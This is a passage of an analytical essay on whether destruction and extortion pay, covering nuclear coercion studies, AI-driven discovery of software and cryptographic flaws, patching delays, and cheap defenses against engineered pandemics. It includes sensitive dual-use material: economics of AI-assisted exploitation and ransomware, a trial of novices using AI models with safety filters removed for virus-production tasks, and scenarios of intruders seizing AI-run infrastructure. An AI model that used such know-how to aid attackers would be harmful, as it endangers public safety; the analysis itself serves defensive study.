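A ruler who is known to enjoy revenge doesn't need any such device, because everyone believes his threats. This weakens the earlier conclusion that a high k selects against rulers who love violence for its own sake. Where threats take few resources, a ruler who enjoys cruelty can collect tribute that a merely greedy one couldn't.

Being able to retaliate helps the victim. If the town can do 75 worth of damage in return, the attacker loses 80 in total by setting the fire, and gains on average from making the threat only if the town yields more than four times in five. But the town must convince the attacker that it would retaliate, even though doing so wouldn't undo the fire.

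By making defense easy, a high k also removes threats of conquest completely, though not threats of destruction. An attacker who could easily capture the town can demand payment for not doing so, but the threat isn't credible if capturing the town would take as many resources as the town is worth.

### Have nuclear threats worked?

If weapons that make destruction easy also made extortion easy, nuclear states should have won large concessions from non-nuclear states. Political scientists have tested this by studying compellent threats, which demand that another state change what it is doing or give something up, whereas deterrent threats only tell it not to act. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that advocates of building a larger arsenal than one's rivals confuse the two by treating weapons suited to preventing a catastrophe as tools for winning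 concessions.

In *Standoffs*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the data contain 242 challenger-target pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them.

| Challenger | Share of threats that succeeded |
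|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20 percent |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32 percent |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 16 percent |
| All other cases | 33 percent |

One study found no statistically significant difference in how often nuclear and nonnuclear challengers' threats succeeded, after adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. Britain's nuclear weapons didn't make Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and American nuclear weapons didn't free the hostages in Tehran.

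Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for these failures fits the arithmetic of threats. Challengers often want a territory or a city, which nuclear weapons can destroy but not seize. Carrying out a nuclear threat would also greatly harm the challenger, because other states might impose sanctions, form hostile alliances or build nuclear weapons themselves. The challenger's own survival is seldom at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept such harm. In the formula, c is very large compared with D. If c were 180 and D were 20, the threat would be worthwhile only if targets yielded more than nine times in ten.

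Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, took a more favorable view of nuclear coercion. He studied 52 pairs of states in 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that states with the larger arsenal were more likely to win. He explains this by brinkmanship, in which each side lets the risk of war rise and waits for the other to back down. For example, a dispute might be worth 20 to each side, while a nuclear war would mean a loss of 200 for the stronger state and 400 for the weaker one. The stronger state can accept a risk of war of up to 10 percent, since a tenth of 200 is 20, but the weaker state can accept only 5 percent and should give way sooner.

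The two camps also dispute each other's data. Kroenig used a standard collection of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85 percent of its entries contain no coercive threat. The collection records a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. An earlier article, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, had reached the same conclusion as their book. Kroenig (2013) attacked that article in a blog post, arguing that its data must be flawed because some of its statistical models imply that weaker states are better at coercion.

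Kroenig's result looks fragile. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalyzed it and found that it didn't hold under other reasonable coding and modeling choices. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, found that a larger arsenal was associated with victory only when the two arsenals were similar in size. A much weaker state usually backs down before a crisis begins, so one that enters a crisis anyway probably has more at stake. If the dispute is worth 60 to the weaker state in the example, it will accept a risk of up to 15 percent and outlast its rival.

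This kind of self-selection is also a problem for Sechser and Fuhrmann. They looked for signs that nuclear states had picked harder disputes and found the reverse. Only 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other challengers. But the selection of values depends on how much each group gains, and a success rate doesn't show how much each group demanded. Suppose nuclear states demand 60, other states demand 20, and each group succeeds half the time. The nuclear states then gain an average of 30 per threat, and the others gain 10. A target may also concede quietly before anyone makes a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a statistical model to allow for this, but unrecorded concessions are hard to rule out.

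Most of the threats in these studies weren't nuclear. When the United States threatened Serbia over Kosovo, for example, no senior official is known to have suggested using nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, counted only cases in which a state explicitly or tacitly threatened nuclear use to change the status quo. They found ten such threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threats against Japan in 1945 and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. Ten cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that nuclear coercion is possible.

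Overall, nuclear weapons seem to be poor tools for extortion, but this is less reassuring about easy destruction in general. Most targets have been protected by the consequences a nuclear attacker would face afterward, which are large compared with the value of most demands. A weapon that did moderate damage, provoked little outrage or hid its user's identity would have a much lower c, and threats to use it might benefit whoever made them even if most victims refused.

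### What selection favors

Burning a town brings the attacker no resources, so selection doesn't usually favor destruction. Destruction can still improve the attacker's relative position, though. Suppose there are ten states worth 100 each, and one of them spends 5 to destroy another. The attacker's share of the total rises from 10 percent to 10.6 percent, but each bystander's share rises to 11.2 percent, so the bystanders benefit more. If there are only two states, the survivor ends up with everything left. Destruction is therefore more tempting when there are few rivals. It can also help with conquest if it kills the owners and leaves the land usable, as a pathogen might, in which case k was lower than it appeared.

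Selection also offers no protection against a disaster that happens only once, because a war that kills everyone leaves nobody to select among. Until then, the habits that lead to such a war may look successful. Suppose a state wins a concession in every crisis by accepting a 1 percent risk of a war that destroys both sides. It has a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 crises unharmed. If it does, it will be rich, and other states may have copied it.

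Extortion brings in resources, so selection favors it when enough victims pay. Even small payments could be enough, because peaceful agents may grow only slightly faster than aggressive ones.

If an attacker demands 20 from each town and spends 5 carrying out the threat against each one that refuses, extortion loses money once more than 80 percent of towns refuse. But each town has a reason to leave refusing to others, because it loses 60 if it refuses and the attacker carries out the threat, but only 20 if it pays, and most of the benefit of discouraging extortion goes to the attacker's other potential victims. If attackers can tell in advance which towns never pay, they have no reason to threaten them, and a town is better off refusing. Otherwise, even towns with very good walls may need an agreement not to pay.

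The difference between holding resources and being safe from destruction also came up in an online discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who introduced the term "locust-like values". One commenter thought that conflict in space would probably be defense-dominant, but also took seriously the possibility that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. When another participant called this contradictory, the commenter answered that "defense dominant" meant roughly that whoever gets to resources first can hold them with little effort against others who want them. The commenter considered vacuum decay a separate issue because it gets nobody any resources.

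The two views are consistent under that definition, which suits an argument about which values gain resources. But the definition is too narrow to support the claim that peaceful agents keep what they hold, since they could be secure against every would-be conqueror and still lose all their resources to an attacker who wanted only to destroy them. It also leaves out extortion, which transfers resources without a fight for control of them. An agent that could credibly threaten universal destruction might extract resources from everyone, however easily they could defend their borders.

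## Is AI making computer systems easier to attack or to defend?

A computer intrusion, like a missile, can hurt a country without first defeating its army. The intruder may be on another continent, and the victim may never learn who it was. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe describes a growing consensus among American military leaders that offense has the advantage in cyberspace, and treats it as a misperception. Scholars also tend to think offense has the advantage but have not reached a consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the debate.

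The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that a large program contains many unnoticed flaws, and an attacker needs only one of them. The defender has to find and repair them all, including those in software bought from suppliers. Attackers who hide their identity can also fail many times without being punished.

### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, replies that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, proposes comparing two quantities for each operation:

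(value of attacking − cost of attacking) and (value of defending − cost of defending)

Whether AI makes computer systems easier to attack or to defend depends on who is attacking whom, and for what purpose. The usual argument leaves out that defenders have complete access to their own systems and can check software for common errors before anyone uses it. In the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) blames most failures of defense on poor management. Attackers have also tended to choose simple goals. Breaking into a network takes few resources, but damaging machinery in a particular way requires knowledge of the machinery that engineers often never write down. The attacker then needs human spies, who are expensive and may be caught.

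Slayton's test case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, a ratio of very roughly 10 to 1. The worm set back the Iranian program by less than three months.

Although the cost ratio looked defense-dominant, Natanz was vulnerable because Iran had spent so little compared with what was at stake. Both sides valued the program at around $10 billion a year. If k was 10 and Iran spent $50 million on defense, the attackers needed to spend only $500 million to get through, and even a delay of nearly three months could have been worth more than $2 billion to them.

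Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since Natanz was a hardened site cut off from outside networks. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, answers that influential cases are worth studying even if they aren't typical, but concedes that the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Better estimates are hard to get because successful intruders seldom reveal their failed attempts, and an organizer of the National Security Agency's defense exercise told Slayton that the exercise didn't record how many attempts a breach took.

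Slayton found in 2017 that skilled labor, rather than technology, accounted for most of the cost to both attackers and defenders. This finding matters more now because AI makes some of that labor much cheaper.

### What happens when AI finds the flaws

In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used software for flaws the organizers had planted. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

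In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model for finding software flaws, and initially gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious (open-source software is software whose code anyone can read). About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

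Whether this helps defenders depends partly on whether the flaws run out. Suppose a defender has repaired a share of a program's flaws, and an attacker independently finds some of the program's flaws at random. The table gives the chance that at least one of the flaws the attacker finds is still unrepaired.

| Share of flaws repaired | Attacker finds 10 | Attacker finds 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 99.9 percent | Nearly certain |
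| 90 percent | 65 percent | Nearly certain |
| 99 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |

Fixing nine-tenths of the flaws still leaves the attacker with better than even odds, and most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few percent, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling result. AI could make a search that thorough affordable for the first time. But when a model stops finding flaws in a program, there may still be others that it can't find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. So if one year's model finds no flaws in a program, that is only weak evidence that the program is safe against the next year's model.

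It therefore matters who gets each new model first. If attackers and defenders use the same model, attackers will mostly find flaws that defenders have already had a chance to repair. Defenders lose that protection if attackers have a better model. OpenAI also tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that the company would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

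But a head start is temporary, and it only helps organizations that get it and act on it. In an August 2026 open letter, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that the companies also argued that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years, and called this period "the defenders' window".

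### Finding is faster than repairing

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. Suppose that finding a flaw takes either side 100 units of effort, and that exploiting or repairing it takes another 20, for a total of 120 each. If AI cuts the effort of finding the flaw to 1 and of exploiting it to 2, but leaves repair at 20, the attacker needs 3 units and the defender needs 21. Both sides need far less effort than before, but the defender now needs seven times as much as the attacker.

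By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked the company to slow down. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs suspicious and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), criticized the company for withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic's explanation is that many reports were recent, some repairs go unannounced and maintainers were overloaded. The company also follows an industry convention of keeping flaws secret for up to 90 days so that users have time to update. This is reasonable, but it makes its claims harder to check.

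Repair was faster where companies fixed their own code. Anthropic says customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws may have been easier to fix, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AI can speed up repairs when the software's owner is ready to act.

Once a repair is released, users have to install it, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install updates, and attackers need 20 days to learn how to exploit a newly repaired flaw. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days.

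Google's threat researchers think something similar may be happening. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The researchers attribute the rise to fast attacks on high-risk flaws rather than a surge in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. They suggest that attackers may be using AI to study published repairs. But Google also identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, and says it may have prevented a large attack by discovering the exploit first.

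Disclosures of new flaws grew even faster, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. This count is a poor measure of danger, because attackers exploited well under 1 percent of the flaws disclosed in those months, and a flaw that a defender finds and repairs raises the count while making people safer. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) made this argument in July, when forecasts pointed to about 66,000 disclosures for the year. The total had passed 100,000 by November 13. Reporting habits also affect the count. In 2024, the Linux project began issuing separate records for thousands of fixes to older versions of its software, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the numbers.

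The total is a better measure of defenders' workload. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found.

Hurried repairs can also break systems. A series of outages in November 2026 affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The NSA's outage had the most direct link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on repairs to PHP, a programming language many websites use, in which AI had helped find flaws. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that some systems did not restart properly after the repairs. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix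 and said that AI had not caused its outage. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. The outages as a group are therefore weak evidence about AI, but the NSA's shows that even a highly skilled defender can disable a system by trying to protect it.

### Software with a proof

Programmers can avoid part of this race by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A computer checks every step of the proof. If the proof rules out a certain kind of flaw, an attacker won't find one no matter how long they search, so k for that route is effectively infinite.

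The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Australian researchers proved correct in 2009. It has only about 8,700 lines of C code, but the whole project took roughly 20 person-years. DARPA later funded its use in an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers who had access to a less important part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls from there.

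Most software has no such proof because writing one has taken so much expert labor. AI may change this. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that many recent mathematical results by AI include proofs that a computer can check, but warns that a checked proof is only as good as the statement it proves, and that experts often have to check the statement. A flawless proof about a banking program could still omit a rule about who may approve a transfer, or assume that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors could leak secrets even when the software running on them was correct.

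People can also let an intruder in. Valeriano cites the political scientist Joseph Nye's observation that almost every intrusion into American networks involves human error. At one bank, Mythos Preview, an AI system watching for unusual behavior, helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls, an attempt that perfect code wouldn't have prevented.

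### When the mathematics fails

Encryption has long been one of the best examples of a defense that requires few resources. Each bit added to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, while adding almost no work for the user. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10 billion billion years. But this assumes that the attacker has no better method than guessing. A mathematical shortcut that reduced the effective length of the key to 64 bits would cut the time to about seven months.

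In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a shortcut that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* also describes a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

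On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. Each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

A replacement was already available because cryptographers had been preparing for quantum computers, which could break several common encryption methods if they were large enough. NIST, the US standards agency, began searching for alternatives in 2016 and published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems to them several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027.

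In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already changing its cryptographic methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). His optimism depends on AI not undermining all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Some of the main new standards use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack doesn't break the US standards but expects it to improve.

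Secrecy gives defenders time to change their methods, but perhaps not much. Two companies had separately found weaknesses within months, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. Changing methods also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. Whoever holds those copies can read them after learning to break the old method.

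### After the transition

The events of 2026 are mostly evidence about a transitional period. Old software contains decades of undiscovered flaws, AI is finding them quickly, and organizations built their repair procedures for a slower pace. Attackers can do well in such a period even if defenders will eventually have the advantage.

Anthropic expects AI to make computer systems easier to defend, because developers will use it to catch flaws before releasing software, leaving attackers far fewer to find. The company sells both the models and the tools for this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is plausible. Developers can search their code for as long as they like before releasing it, and can send a single fix to every user. Mathematical proofs could make parts of the most important software immune to whole classes of attack.

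The argument for a lasting offensive advantage is that many computer systems will never be well secured. Factories and hospitals keep machines for decades, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. If AI lets people write ten times as much software, defenders may have ten times as much to check. Each stronger model may also find flaws that the last one missed. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report on AI and cybersecurity, concludes that the net advantage isn't predetermined and that how people develop and use AI can affect it.

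Both cases can be right about different systems. AI could make a well-funded company that repairs its software within hours much harder to attack, while making a town's water utility with old equipment easier to attack. Slayton's point that the balance depends on the particular adversaries would then matter even more than it did for Stuxnet. For the argument about gentle values, this means a peaceful society benefits little from cheap defensive tools unless it is organized well enough to use them.

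### What a cyberattack can win

Theft brings resources to the thief, so selection can favor it. With stolen information, unlike stolen money, the victim keeps the original, but the thief may still gain nearly all its value. A stolen copy of an advanced AI model could give a rival the equivalent of a large skilled workforce without the cost of training the model.

Attackers usually gain nothing directly from sabotage, but they can gain from threatening it. Suppose a criminal spends $5 to break into each victim's network, then demands $100 to restore the victim's files and loses nothing by leaving them locked. The extortion is profitable if more than 5 percent of victims pay. If AI reduces the cost of breaking in to $1, that threshold falls to 1 percent. States seem to have had less success with such threats. Valeriano, summarizing research with two colleagues, reports that serious cyber operations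 intended to force concessions are rare and much less effective than other kinds of coercion.

Taking control of a country's computers is the closest a cyberattack comes to conquest. In the past, an intruder who did this still could not govern the country's people or work its land. That limit weakens as machines do more of the work. If AI systems ran a country's factories, farms and weapons, an intruder who controlled those systems could take the output and turn the weapons against their owners without sending an army across the border.

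The intruder would still need to keep control after the owners noticed. The owners could disconnect the machines, but a society that depended on them would suffer while they were off. The malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration in November stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, even though no attack was involved.

Using the same software everywhere would increase the danger. Suppose 100 human garrisons guard a border, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of surrendering to a bribe. The chance that even half of them surrender is practically zero. But if 100 robot garrisons run identical software, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that gives control of it, the owner has a 10 percent chance of losing them all at once. The owner could use several different systems, but would then have to find and repair the flaws in each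 one separately.

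## Can defense against engineered disease become cheap?

Biology is the standard example of an offense-dominant domain because a pathogen copies itself at no cost to whoever released it, while vaccine makers have to produce a dose for every person and health workers have to deliver it. A software company, by contrast, can send one repair to all its users overnight.

If an outbreak begins with 100 cases and the number doubles every three days, about 100,000 people will have caught the disease after 30 days, and about 100 million after 60 days if nothing slows it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that vaccines can't keep up with this kind of growth. Official plans aim for a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but he points out that the omicron variant of the coronavirus infected a quarter of the US population, and perhaps half of Europe's,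 in the 100 days after its sequencing. Scientists can already design some vaccines within a day, but testing, manufacturing and distribution take most of the time.

A pandemic costs far more than preparing for one. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion in lost output, lives and health. The government's main vaccine program that year had a budget of about $18 billion. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, which is about 0.4 percent of the estimated damage.

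A country may be able to afford good defenses even if k is very low. Suppose an attacker who spends $1 million forces a country to spend $10 billion, which makes k one ten-thousandth. The country can easily afford that. But if k stayed the same against a hostile state with a budget of $1 billion, safety would cost $10 trillion. That figure may be too high, because a defense that blocks nearly all airborne transmission could work about as well against an expensive virus as against a cheap one.

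### How an outbreak dies out

An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Let R be that average when nobody takes precautions, and let e be the share of transmission that precautions prevent. The outbreak shrinks when

R × (1 − e) < 1

To stop an outbreak, precautions must prevent more than two-thirds of transmission if R is 3, and more than 93 percent if R is 15, roughly the figure for measles. A single measure that blocks 75 percent would stop a disease with an R of 3 but not measles. Two independent measures that each block 75 percent let through a sixteenth of transmission, which is just enough to stop measles.

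Defense against disease therefore has a threshold, much like the defense of Garfinkel and Dafoe's ten-point front. Spending only slows an outbreak until defense reaches the threshold, after which outbreaks die out wherever they start. Esvelt proposes reaching it with measures that work against almost any pathogen, since nobody knows which one to expect.

### Early warning and respirators

Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport, whereas ordinary laboratory tests look for particular pathogens. A computer then searches for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. This could reveal a new disease before doctors notice it, which matters most for infections like HIV that spread for years before causing obvious illness. If cases double every three days, a warning 15 days earlier comes when there are only 1/32 as many cases.

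Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network covering major airports worldwide might cost only tens of millions. It is still unclear how sensitive systems at those prices would be. In 2026 the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity was inviting research proposals on the cost and sensitivity of such systems. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early project of this kind, continues as part of SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded.

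A warning helps only if people can act on it. Esvelt would first protect the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and health care, by giving them respirators with a battery-powered pump that pushes filtered air into a mask. Someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus. A good powered respirator would cut this to between one and six, and Esvelt suggests adding germicidal lights to deal with the rest.

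Esvelt estimates that stockpiling equipment for a seventh of the population should cost less than $300 per person. For the United States, the total would be up to about $15 billion if that figure is per worker, or $100 billion if it is per resident. Either is affordable, but the estimate depends on a respirator comfortable enough to wear all day and reliable enough that people would go to work during a deadly pandemic. In 2022, no such respirator was available at an acceptable price.

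### Cleaning indoor air

People spend about 90 percent of their time indoors, and the most contagious diseases tend to spread through the air. Cleaning that air has an advantage over masks because it can protect people before anyone knows there is an outbreak. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) compares the options by equivalent air changes per hour, meaning the amount of fresh air needed to reduce the live pathogens in a room as much as each option does.

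Opening windows in eight hospitals produced a median of 28 air changes an hour, more than twice the usual standard for high-risk hospital rooms. But heating or cooling that much air is expensive in most climates. Another option is to shine conventional germicidal ultraviolet light across the top of a room, above people's heads. This achieved the equivalent of 24 air changes an hour against tuberculosis in hospital rooms, and a fixture bought in bulk costs about $300 a year to own and run. It requires high ceilings, however, because the light can injure skin and eyes.

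Far-ultraviolet light has a short wavelength that barely penetrates living skin or eyes but still disables viruses, which are much smaller than human cells. Lamps can therefore shine it directly into an occupied room. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested it in a room where staff cleaning mouse cages released a mouse virus that is harmless to humans. They turned on four ceiling lamps every other week and found 99.8 percent less infectious virus in the air when the lamps were on.

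Removing a given share of the virus from the air doesn't necessarily prevent the same share of infections, because people also infect one another at close range and in other rooms. Three recent trials in care homes tested this directly.

| Device | Setting | Change in infections | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable air filters | 91 English homes, about half with filters | 8 percent fewer | 36 percent fewer to 33 percent more |
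| Conventional ultraviolet | Shared areas of four Australian homes | 9 percent fewer | 23 percent fewer to 9 percent more |
| Far-ultraviolet | Shared rooms of one Danish home | 88 percent fewer | 66 to 96 percent fewer |
| Far-ultraviolet | Shared rooms and bedrooms of another Danish home | 31 percent fewer | 77 percent fewer to 107 percent more |

The English trial, *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026), was the largest and found no detectable benefit. Critics told CIDRAP News (*Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*) that the filters were too small and ran on low settings. Two of them separately calculated that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. The trial also counted residents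 as using a filter even if it was running at only a fifth of checks. Hay said the trial's main advantage is that it estimates how well filters are likely to work in real care homes, which have trouble making sure equipment is working. Both points seem right. The trial is weak evidence about what clean air could do, but it shows how a defense that needs daily cooperation can fail.

The Australian trial (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025, *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*) found no significant difference on its main measure. A secondary analysis of the whole 110 weeks found 12.2 percent fewer infections a week. The devices were only in shared spaces, so they couldn't stop infections in bedrooms.

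The Danish result is much larger but much less reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did not assign homes at random and tested each arrangement of lamps in only one home. The home with more lamps benefited less. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria, so the lamps are unlikely to explain an 88 percent drop. The paper, whose listed affiliations include the lamps' manufacturer, describes its results as preliminary.

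A French trial that was due to finish in April 2026 could provide better evidence. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, researchers installed 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes and hid light-blocking filters in some of them, so that nobody on site could tell which were working.

Far-ultraviolet lamps are still expensive. Esvelt estimated that covering 100 square meters costs $10,000 to $20,000 a year. An office with 10 square meters per worker would pay $1,000 to $2,000 per worker a year. Esvelt estimates that common infections cost the US economy about $2,000 per worker each year, so the lamps would pay for themselves only if they prevented at least half of that loss. Light-emitting diodes could be much cheaper, but in 2022 they needed to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete.

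The safety of far-ultraviolet light is less settled than its efficacy against airborne viruses. Lerner and colleagues found only one long-term study in humans, which followed six eye doctors for a year at low doses. The lamps also produce ozone, which can harm the lungs unless ventilation or carbon filters remove it. *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens* (2026) finds that low doses can disable many respiratory viruses but that bacterial spores are much harder to kill.

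None of these trials comes close to showing that clean air could stop a pathogen as contagious as measles. A 9 percent reduction would lower R only from 15 to 13.7. Still, the trials tested limited equipment in parts of buildings, and the mouse-room result suggests that stronger systems could remove far more virus. Combining clean air with respirators and early warning could plausibly reach the threshold, but nobody has demonstrated this.

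### The hardest case

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including Adamala and Agashe, warned against trying. Their paper's manuscript was titled *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*.

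Immune systems recognize many invaders by their molecular shape, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not control them either. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse describe the group's 300-page technical report, which warns that such bacteria could spread around the world, kill people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. They also note that these risks are uncertain.

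Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible within 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. Kate Adamala, who once worked toward making mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the remaining steps don't depend on breakthroughs that might never happen.

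Respirators and air filters don't rely on the immune system, so they might still protect people, but they can't protect forests or wheat fields. Shulman guesses that, with years of warning, some rich countries could live under the precautions used in the most secure laboratories, though it would take most of their economic output, as in the Second World War. Growing food in sealed greenhouses would greatly increase the cost.

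The scientists therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms. This may well be the best available defense, but it works only if everyone refrains, and cheap defense was supposed to protect people even when some do not.

### How much AI helps attackers

AI could weaken defenders by giving more people the skills to make dangerous pathogens. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this concern with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without some of their usual safety filters.

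Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did tend to get further through the procedures. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

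The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests didn't translate into equally large gains in the laboratory in 2025. It is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or how much AI would help a trained biologist.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "high" risk threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and a "critical" threshold for those that could help experts create dangerous new ones. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. These precautions are consistent with the trial's result, since a company may reasonably act before it has proof of harm.

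AI can also help defenders, for instance by spotting unusual sequences in wastewater. But faster vaccine design would save little time, because design already takes only a day. Getting protection to everyone who needs it is the slow part, as it is with software flaws.

### Who could gain from a pandemic

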